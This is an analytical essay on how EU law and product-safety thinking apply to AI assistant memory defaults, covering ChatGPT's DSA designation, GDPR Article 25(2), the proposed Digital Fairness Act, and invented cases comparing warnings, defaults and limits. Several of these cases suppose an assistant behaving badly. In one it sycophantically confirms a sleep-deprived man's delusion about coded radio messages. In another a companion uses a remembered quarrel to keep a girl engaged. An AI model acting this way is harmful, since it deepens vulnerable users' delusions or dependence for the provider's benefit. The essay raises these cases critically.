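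A private conversation with an assistant does not fit the definition of an online platform well, because the company does not publish it. On 31 August 2026, the Commission instead designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the DSA's strictest tier. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had a reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* explains that the Commission made the designation because ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and could face fines of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

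The 159 million are people who use ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that most people experience the product as a chat, which does not necessarily search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions, so the status of the chat is uncertain. The chat could still come under the DSA's risk rules if it counts as a system related to the search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for this.

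The choice of category also affects which articles apply. Articles 25, 27 and 28 apply to online platforms, so designating ChatGPT as a search engine does not by itself bring it under them. Article 38 requires both very large platforms and very large search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests or behaviour.

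Suppose ChatGPT has inferred from earlier chats that someone likes quiet, expensive restaurants, and uses this to choose which web pages to show when they ask where to eat. That looks much like a recommendation based on profiling, so Article 38 would probably give the user a right to results that don't rely on profiling. The same right may not extend to the advice about the job offer, which involves no search and no list of other people's content, so the law could protect someone choosing a restaurant more than someone choosing a job.

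Even where Article 38 applies, the company can leave profiling on until the user selects the option without profiling. The article may require little change to ChatGPT, because users can already turn memory off.

The designation may do more for people who study ChatGPT's memory feature than for those who use it. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study these risks. They could ask how many people have ever opened the memory settings, or how often a stored note changes which sources ChatGPT recommends. OpenAI might reply that a request about career advice has nothing to do with search. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the designation also covers the chat, which is uncertain.

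These duties also depend on a company's size and on where it puts its chatbot. The Commission has said that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrates them into a service the Commission has already designated, as Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports. A chatbot inside a large social network could thus be subject to duties that would not apply to the same model in a small separate app.

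### A choice that lasts

A right to an option without profiling does little for users if the product keeps undoing their choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling but later returned them to the profiled one.

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the alternative easy to find and to preserve users' choice when they restarted the app or moved to another section. The court treated automatically resetting that choice as a manipulative design of the kind Article 25 prohibits. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million. The ruling came in a fast procedure for provisional orders and covered only users in the Netherlands. Meta said it would appeal.

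ChatGPT's main memory switch would probably pass a similar test, because it stays off once a user turns it off, and OpenAI respected that choice when it added chat-history memory. An unpersonalized temporary chat would not be enough on its own, because the user has to select it before every conversation.

Gemini is a closer case. The "Try without personalization" button beside an answer changes only that reply, while Personal Intelligence, once a user has accepted it, is on in every new chat. For a lasting change, users can disconnect their apps in the settings. A judge who followed the Amsterdam court's reasoning might want a lasting refusal to be as convenient as acceptance.

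Even so, the ruling protects choices people have already made, and the person with the job offer has not made one.

### Data protection by default

Article 25(2) of the GDPR is the rule in force that comes closest to setting a default for an AI assistant's memory. It requires a company to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. The rule is meant to protect users who have never opened the settings. The company must also be able to show that it complies.

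How strict the rule is depends on how the company describes its purpose. For example, an assistant might have stored the model of someone's underwater camera and a note about their fear of failure.

| Purpose | Is the camera model necessary? | Is the note about fear necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a flash trigger | Yes | No |
| Answer a question about a job offer | No | Arguable |
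| Carry facts about the user into later chats | Yes | Yes |

Under the last description, nearly any note becomes necessary because storing notes is itself the purpose, so the rule would hardly restrict memory. If each question counted as a separate purpose, the company would have to justify every use, but it would also have trouble saving anything, because it does not know what the user will ask later.

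European data protection authorities have tried to stop companies from describing their purposes vaguely. In a 2013 opinion on earlier legislation with the same principle, they gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too general. "Giving more relevant responses" seems similarly general. A company could say more precisely, for example, that it stores dietary needs to improve recipes, but it would then have to explain why it also uses them in career advice.

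The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, examined a related question in 2023, when Meta argued in a case against Germany's competition authority that it needed people's data to provide the personalized service they had signed up for. The court accepted that personalized content could be useful to users but doubted that it was necessary for a social network, which could offer an equivalent service without it. The judgment concerned Meta's legal grounds for using the data, not Article 25(2), but a regulator could apply the same distinction between useful and necessary to an AI assistant's memory, since ChatGPT answered questions for more than a year before it had any memory across conversations.

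The companies could reply that memory is now part of the product, and that an assistant that forgets everything is not equivalent to one that knows which camera the user owns. This argument is stronger than Meta's, because people do ask assistants to remember things. It works best for the few saved memories that users asked for, because the user has supplied the purpose. The company still has to explain why it needed to keep the others before anyone asked it to.

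The rule allows defaults between drawing on all past conversations and remembering nothing. A company might save only the notes a user requests, delete notes after six months unless the user keeps them, or use a fact only for the kind of task in which it came up. These options would differ in how well they protect the person with the job offer, who never asked the assistant to record a fear.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing sensitive data, including data about health, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the most obvious exception is the person's explicit consent. Silence does not count as consent under EU law, nor does a box the company ticked in advance, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2019. Someone who describes a rash may agree to the assistant using that information to answer, but it is much less clear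 that they have agreed to the assistant saving it for later conversations.

For these topics, the law comes close to requiring opt-in memory, and Anthropic's opt-in setting for sensitive notes fits this well. The rule could affect many users, since more than half of the people in Dash and colleagues' study had at least one such memory. The note about fear of failure would probably fall outside the rule, unless a regulator treated it as information about mental health.

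In Europe, OpenAI delayed chat-history memory and then asked free users before turning it on, which would make sense for a company unsure how regulators would apply these rules. Article 25(2) gives regulators a basis for demanding a narrower default, but they or a court would have to decide what is necessary for a product the law's drafters did not have in mind.

### The Digital Fairness Act and manipulative design

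On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The proposal is not yet binding, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Goodwin expected in 2025 that the law could enter into force by late 2027. The rules would apply 12 months later, so companies might not have to comply until late 2028.

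The 2005 directive already covers any business that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based. But it was written for a market that predates personalization and in-app purchases, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that current law was sufficient, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) partly agrees in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writing that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but that the practices have spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time.

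Article 10 would prohibit businesses from running online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every business with an online interface. It would therefore cover how ChatGPT asks people to turn memory on, whether ChatGPT is a platform, a search engine or something else.

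The proposal also blacklists ten dark patterns, interfaces designed to deceive people or push them into choices they would not otherwise make. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentions fake notifications, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, lists pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Others include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and needlessly complicated ways of refusing. A regulator would not have to show that one of these designs was unfair in a particular case. The Commission could add to the list without a new law and could itself fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements across several countries.

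These bans would have prohibited much of what US banks did to move customers out of the protective overdraft default. An assistant that asked someone every week to turn on memory after they had declined it could also violate them. A separate article would forbid designs that undermine compliance with the new digital rules, such as putting a required switch where almost nobody would find it.

A switch that starts on is harder to challenge legally if it is described accurately. It may influence people through inertia, but so does a switch that starts off. If that influence alone counted as a material distortion, every default would be suspect. A regulator would have a better case if the company knew from its own tests that most users misunderstood the setting and that many would change it after seeing its effects.

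The proposal would state explicitly that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that consumer law protects, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company could therefore not escape the rules by arguing that its free users never buy anything.

### Who counts as vulnerable

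EU consumer law normally judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer, someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice foreseeably affects an identifiable group of especially vulnerable people, regulators can judge it by its effect on an average member of that group instead.

The 2005 directive ties vulnerability to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposal would refer to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that events in people's lives can make them vulnerable, whatever category they belong to. Someone who turns to an assistant after a bereavement might gain protection that the 2005 list did not clearly give them.

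Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied with the words "of such gravity", which could exclude many people affected by financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness. These states can change how someone responds to a company, and companies can observe them and adapt to them. For example, a bad week before an interview may make timid advice persuasive, but a court may not consider it grave enough.

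A person who doesn't know what an assistant remembers would also fit this test poorly. Not knowing is not an infirmity, and it differs from credulity, because even a sceptical person can be unaware that the assistant has stored a note. If most users are mistaken about what an assistant stores, a regulator would do better to argue that the average consumer does not understand memory. The Court of Justice left room for this argument in 2024, in a case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside loans, when it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

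This argument could support a duty to explain memory more clearly, because consumer law prohibits companies from leaving out information that the average consumer needs to make a decision. It would not necessarily lead to a different default.

### An off switch instead of a default

Article 17 concerns addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for returning every day and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It mainly requires companies to let users turn such features off. According to Stanciuc, it covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, as well as features that the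 company could reasonably have foreseen would have that effect.

The Commission had considered going further. *Major EU Digital Fairness Act policy options laid out in research request* (Bertuzzi and Tar, 2025) reported that, in June 2025, the options for an outside study included disabling addictive features by default. In its impact assessment, the Commission then considered switching off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, presented the result as "more choice and control for consumers" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026).

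For EDRi, Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat had instead demanded that features that encourage people to spend time or money stay off until the user explicitly chooses them, with a single, clearly visible way to turn them off again. In response to the proposal, Domínguez de Olazábal argues that people may enjoy an engaging service without wanting the company to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intended. Domínguez de Olazábal also considers the proposal inconsistent because it bans some manipulative designs outright but leaves people to defend themselves against others.

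Domínguez de Olazábal also predicts that the switches will end up like cookie banners. Companies made consent to tracking tedious to navigate, and the resulting frustration became an argument for weakening privacy law. If every service adds another page of confusing controls, users may blame the EU. A company accused of manipulation might also cite its off switch as a defence, although Article 10 could prohibit the feature whether or not the user can disable it. Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to clarify how the two articles relate.

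The consultation before the proposal gives EDRi some support. In the European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), 58 percent of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design supported turning the features off by default and letting consumers opt in, and 78 percent supported this for minors.

The 58 percent figure is 877 out of 1,509 people and organizations. The consultation had 1,733 respondents outside an organized campaign, so about 51 percent of them supported the idea. Respondents could choose several measures, and 794 supported giving consumers more control over addictive features. The figures therefore don't show how many would have preferred a protective default to an off switch if they could choose only one.

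The Commission warned that respondents to the consultation were not a representative sample of the EU population. More than a third of the consumers who gave a country lived in the Netherlands. Support also differed greatly between consumers and businesses. More than half of the consumers who wanted action supported off-by-default settings for everyone, but no proposed measure on addictive design had the support of more than 32 percent of large companies or 18 percent of business associations. The consultation is good evidence that many engaged consumers want protective defaults, but not that most Europeans do.

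The Commission's concern about consumer experience is the better of its two reasons. A person who likes autoplay would have to turn it on, just as the owner of an underwater camera would have to turn on memory. This is a real inconvenience, but a small one if the switch is easy to find. Disruption to business models is a weaker reason, because this law is supposed to change businesses that depend on people overlooking a setting. Still, some useful free services might shrink or start charging, and their users would have reason to mind.

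EDRi is disappointed by the proposal, but *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, supports it for its clearer guardrails. The blacklist is a good reason for that support, since it would stop companies from wearing people down until they agree. The Commission has proposed many of the rules that would keep companies from undermining a protective default, but it has not proposed the default itself.

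### Would memory count?

Whether Article 17 would apply to memory depends on what "certain AI interactions" includes and on what a particular product uses memory for. A companion that brings up a remembered quarrel to draw the user back into conversation could plausibly encourage compulsive use, while an assistant that remembers a teacher has 25 pupils probably does not. The same memory system can do both, so regulators might have to judge individual uses of a note. If a company's own figures showed that memory makes people return more often or talk for longer, it would be harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the effect.

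Article 17 would probably change little for memory even if it applied. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already let users turn memory off, and the companies could still keep it on by default. The article also concerns excessive use, while bad career advice can cause harm in a single short conversation.

The proposal sets firmer limits on advertising. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the business knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or if the profiling uses specially protected data such as health information. The ban would apply outside the platforms the DSA already covers, and adults could not waive it by leaving a setting on.

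The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Article 12 does not include this ban, although 85 percent of consultation respondents who wanted action on personalization supported restricting such advertising. If a company let advertisers draw on an assistant's memory, it could not use a note about an illness to choose an advertisement. But it might be able to use the note about fear of failure to sell the same person a confidence course, unless a regulator could show that this was manipulative or otherwise unfair.

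## The three protections tried on the same cases

EU law mostly sets out what companies must and must not do. Legal scholars and safety engineers have older methods of dividing responsibility, in which they start with an accident and look for the cheapest or most reliable way to prevent it.

### Who can prevent a mistake most cheaply

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argue that if economic efficiency were the only goal, the cost of an accident would fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. They say a society may also care about fairness and who ends up richer or poorer.

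Courts judging negligence often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, which is the size of the loss times its probability. A $10 precaution is worth taking against a 1 percent chance of losing $5,000, because the expected loss is $50. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that Calabresi wanted courts to decide only who was best placed to make this comparison and act on it. They describe a Venice court that used similar reasoning in 2003, after a girl fell against a glass wall in her school gym. The school began using unbreakable glass only after the accident. The court held the education authorities liable, noting that the girl could have done little except give up the class. Someone who doesn't know that an assistant keeps notes is in a similar position, because their only sure precaution is to stop confiding in it.

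Under the rule, the provider isn't always responsible for prevention, because the burden of prevention includes any usefulness that people lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million users would each need 20 minutes a year to learn what their assistant stores and check it, or about 333,000 hours in total. The provider could instead spend 5,000 hours building a limit that makes each user retype things for one minute a month. This would take less time, 205,000 hours in total. If the retyping took two minutes a month, the total would be 405,000 hours, and leaving the work to users would take less time, provided they did it successfully.

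When nobody knows who could prevent the harm most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the side that can more easily get the other to act. This rule also favours making the provider responsible. OpenAI can pay users to test a settings page, but millions of users can't easily pay OpenAI jointly for a different default.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, identify a weakness in the rule when either of two parties could prevent an accident but neither knows who could do it more cheaply. Care by one also protects the other from liability, so each has a reason to leave it to the other, and both may do too little. In their model, fines for breaking a rule of conduct work better because they apply even if no accident happens. The model assumes an ideal regulator, leaving out problems such as companies gaining influence over it. Still, the argument suits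 an assistant's memory, because few people could ever prove in court that a stored note made them lose a job.

### Design first, warnings last

*The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) describes the usual order of protections in product safety. Designers should first try to remove a hazard, then put a guard between it and the user, and then use warnings, which are generally less reliable.

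For memory, removing the hazard means not storing a note or not retrieving it. A protective default resembles what Laughery and Wogalter call a procedural guard, such as the prescription a patient needs before getting a drug. With memory, though, users have to approve the risk without an expert to assess it for them.

European Union law requires this order for machinery. Manufacturers must eliminate hazards or minimise risks, then take protective measures, then inform users of the remaining risks, "in the order given". They must also allow for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A chatbot is not a machine in this sense, but overlooking a settings page is also highly predictable behaviour.

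US law used to give warnings more weight. Under a 1965 comment in the second version of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe when they did was not defective. The drafters of the third version rejected this. They wrote that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", so if a warning would leave significant risks and a manufacturer can reasonably adopt a safer design, it must do so.

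*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (Texas Supreme Court, 1998) concerned a 16-inch tyre that exploded while Roberto Martinez was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this, with a picture of an explosion throwing a worker into the air. But Martinez had taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he believed the rim was 16 inches too. Competitors already used a stronger design for the part that holds a tyre to its rim, and the court upheld the jury's finding that Goodrich's tyre was defective. The dissenting judges thought the warning was clear enough, and noted that few such accidents had been reported with tyres that carried it.

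Martinez could have understood the label without realising that it applied to the rim in front of him. Similarly, a user may know that the assistant's memory can affect its advice without suspecting that it has affected the advice they are reading.

### What users lose, and what only they know

*Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) discusses personal autonomy, consumer choice, cost and performance as interests that may sometimes outweigh product safety.

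Laughery and Wogalter give the example of car seats that recline almost flat. A seat belt doesn't properly protect a passenger who is lying back, and most people don't know this. Manufacturers could build seats that don't recline so far, but they believe customers want the feature, and a tired driver can use it to rest in a parked car. A guard could keep that benefit by stopping the car from driving while a seat is flat. A limit on memory could work in a similar way, letting the assistant use a note about an illness in answers about medicines but not about holidays.

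In *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, Jensen criticises the standard order for assuming that one kind of measure is always more effective than the next. A crude limit could indeed do worse than a good notice.

Another objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the consequences. Henderson and Rachlinski (2000), in *Product-Related Risk and Cognitive Biases*, accept that manufacturers know more about their products, but point out that consumers have more control over how they use them. If manufacturers had to pay for every injury, consumers would have less reason to be careful. Manufacturers might also exaggerate risks to sell unnecessary safety features. Moral hazard matters more for users who know that an assistant confuses files but stop checking its work than for users who don't know there is anything to be careful about.

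Only users can see some hazards, such as a partner who shares their account or a note about an illness they have recovered from.

Competition between providers may not solve the problem either. Hylton (2013) writes that product liability law mostly concerns products whose benefits consumers can see but whose risks they can't, and that markets are unlikely to regulate such products well. Memory fits this description closely, as the flash trigger and job offer examples show.

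### How anyone can become vulnerable

EU consumer law treats vulnerable people as exceptions to the average consumer. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) argues that nearly everyone is potentially vulnerable online. It distinguishes dispositional vulnerability, a potential weakness, from occurrent vulnerability, a weakness that has appeared. For example, someone who has had an upsetting experience at work may be easy to influence for a few days afterwards.

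Companies can collect data on how people respond to an interface, adjust it for each person and learn more about them over time. Helberger and colleagues argue that holding a profile of what persuades people makes them dispositionally vulnerable, even if the company doesn't use it. A note about a user's fear of failure could likewise have no effect for months and then matter the week the user gets a job offer, though it is not quite such a profile.

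The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) also found that most consumers, if not all, may experience vulnerability. Critics of this universal view worry that it hides the needs of particular groups. Helberger and colleagues reply that the risk still varies, and that a naive user is more likely to be misled than a tech-savvy one. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) is more cautious. It would keep the average consumer as the standard and clarify how situations create vulnerability, for example in the explanatory recitals of the Digital Fairness Act.

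If vulnerability depends on the situation, a provider can't protect everyone by listing vulnerable groups in advance. It needs protections that also work for people who are only temporarily vulnerable.

### Five invented cases

Suppose a provider could choose between three protections. The warning is a line under any reply that used a stored note, saying what the note was. The default keeps memory off until someone turns it on. The limit stops the assistant from using notes about health or feelings in answers on other subjects, whatever the settings.

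A 14-year-old girl talks to the assistant every night and thinks of it as a friend. It asks how things went with the classmate she quarrelled with. To judge this friendship, she would have to know that the question came from stored text and that the company benefits when she comes back. The company can see how often she writes, how late and about what, though it may not know her age. From the warning, she would learn that the assistant remembered the quarrel, but she may like that, and she would probably turn memory on for the same reason. The limit doesn't apply, because the conversation is about feelings. A ban on memory for minors would protect her better, if the company knew she was a minor. Until then, she is the one harmed by the mistake, perhaps because she neglects other friendships, and her parents may learn of it months later.

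A retiree told the assistant about his cancer during treatment, and the assistant saved a note about it. He has now been well for a year and asks for help planning a long walking tour in Norway. The assistant suggests a few quiet days near home. To recognize the problem, he would have to know that the note exists, suspect that it affected the plan, and imagine what the assistant would have suggested without it. The company doesn't know that he has recovered, but it could test how such notes change travel advice.

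The warning could help him only if he reads it, because he could then reply that he is well now. The default protects him unless he turned memory on to keep track of his medicines. The limit works best here. When his health matters, as with travel insurance, he can mention it in his question. Without the limit, he loses a trip and nobody records the loss, so the company has no complaint to learn from.

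When a family shares one account, the provider may not know which of them is typing. Suppose the mother has asked about separating from her husband. He later asks for ideas for their wedding anniversary, and the assistant recommends a counsellor. Under the reply, a warning reads, "This answer used a note that you are considering a separation". The warning does more harm than the recommendation because it reveals what she asked about. The default fails because whoever turns memory on does so for everyone, so the mother can be harmed by a setting she never saw. The limit may fail because both questions are about the marriage. To avoid this, each of them would have to know that the assistant treats them as one person. The provider could try to tell them apart by their writing, but that would be another form of profiling.

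The fourth person is a man who has hardly slept for a week and now believes that strangers are sending him messages through the radio. He asks the assistant to help decode them, and it agrees that there is a pattern. With his judgement failing, he would have to recognise that its agreement proves nothing. The company can't diagnose him, but it can test in advance how its models respond to such beliefs.

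He would have to act on the warning when he is least able to. Turning memory off could stop the assistant from resuming the decoding the next day, but it could also hide signs that he is getting worse. Neither the default nor the limit stops the assistant from agreeing with him within one conversation, since sycophancy doesn't require memory. He needs a different limit, on what the assistant will confirm, and help from another person. Calabresi and Melamed note that the law may let people sell their house, but not while drunk or incompetent. Similarly, the fact that he accepted a setting on an ordinary day is a poor reason to let the assistant encourage his beliefs now. If it does, he and the people close to him bear the consequences.

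The last person is an accountant who wants the assistant to remember forty clients, their deadlines and the format of each letter. She knows how memory works and checks what it has stored. The warning soon becomes a nuisance, and she can change the default with one click. The limit fails her because she has to re-enter a client's medical expenses, which may affect a tax return, each time. The provider doesn't know which details matter to which client, so she is better able to catch a figure that has moved from one file to another. If she misses it, she and her client face the consequences.

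*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a way to separate the accountant's responsibility from the retiree's. It would judge users by what they knew or could have known about how an AI system behaves, and treat developers as knowing about any risk that appeared in the system's logs or their own risk assessments. The accountant could then bear more of the blame for a mixed-up file than the retiree would for a spoiled holiday.

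Jurors may not draw the line there. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) found that 69 of 190 mock jurors assigned some fault to an AI system in at least one scenario. In a second phase, some of that blame shifted to the victim or the user, even after the researchers allowed for proportional rescaling. The experiment didn't concern memory, but a notice under the retiree's travel plan could give jurors another reason to think he should have known better.

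### How the protections compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the five cases and the earlier evidence on warnings and defaults.

| Protection | Knowledge it demands | Resistance to company pressure | Cost to informed users | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | High: users must notice it, understand it and act | Low: the company chooses the wording and timing | Low: some interruption | High: users can ignore or dismiss it |
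| Protective default | Low until the company invites users to change it, then high | Low, unless rules restrict the invitations | Low: one setting, and some notes they miss at first | High: one switch |
| Limit | Almost none | High, though the company may define its scope narrowly | Low to high, depending on what it blocks | Low: only the provider or lawmaker can change it |

Being easy to reverse makes a protection better only if the user can tell when it is wrong for them. The retiree could turn memory off in seconds but has no reason to try. The accountant would notice a bad limit within a day and could complain about it, but couldn't remove it.

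### Where combinations do better

Laughery and Wogalter regard guards and warnings as complements to a safer design. Suppose memory would distort 100 replies. A notice alone might help users catch 20 of them, leaving 80. If a limit prevented 90 of the distortions and the notice helped users catch 2 of the other 10, 8 would remain. Most of that reduction comes from the limit, which could also make the notice more effective by making it rarer.

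For the retiree, memory could be off by default. Once he turned it on, the assistant could use a note about his illness only for medical questions, and it would show a notice in doubtful cases, such as a question about travelling with his medicines. This combination would be little trouble for him and wouldn't depend on his noticing every mistake.

The accountant could turn memory on once and keep a separate memory for each client. Each client's memory would then need an exception to the limit on health notes. These exceptions would be safer than a general one, because a note about one client's illness could not affect advice to another client or advice about the accountant's own holiday.

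Before showing the family any notices, the provider needs to ask whether more than one person will use the account. It could ask this during setup and offer each person a separate profile. Only the mother would then see a notice about her note. If the family skipped the question, the provider could keep notices general and put the details behind a password, but the password would not help if the whole family shared it.

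More protections don't always help. For the girl, a ban on memory would need a safety exception like the one in the proposed EU KIDS Act. Also turning memory off by default for users whose age the company doesn't know would help less, since she would turn it on the first time the assistant offered to remember her.
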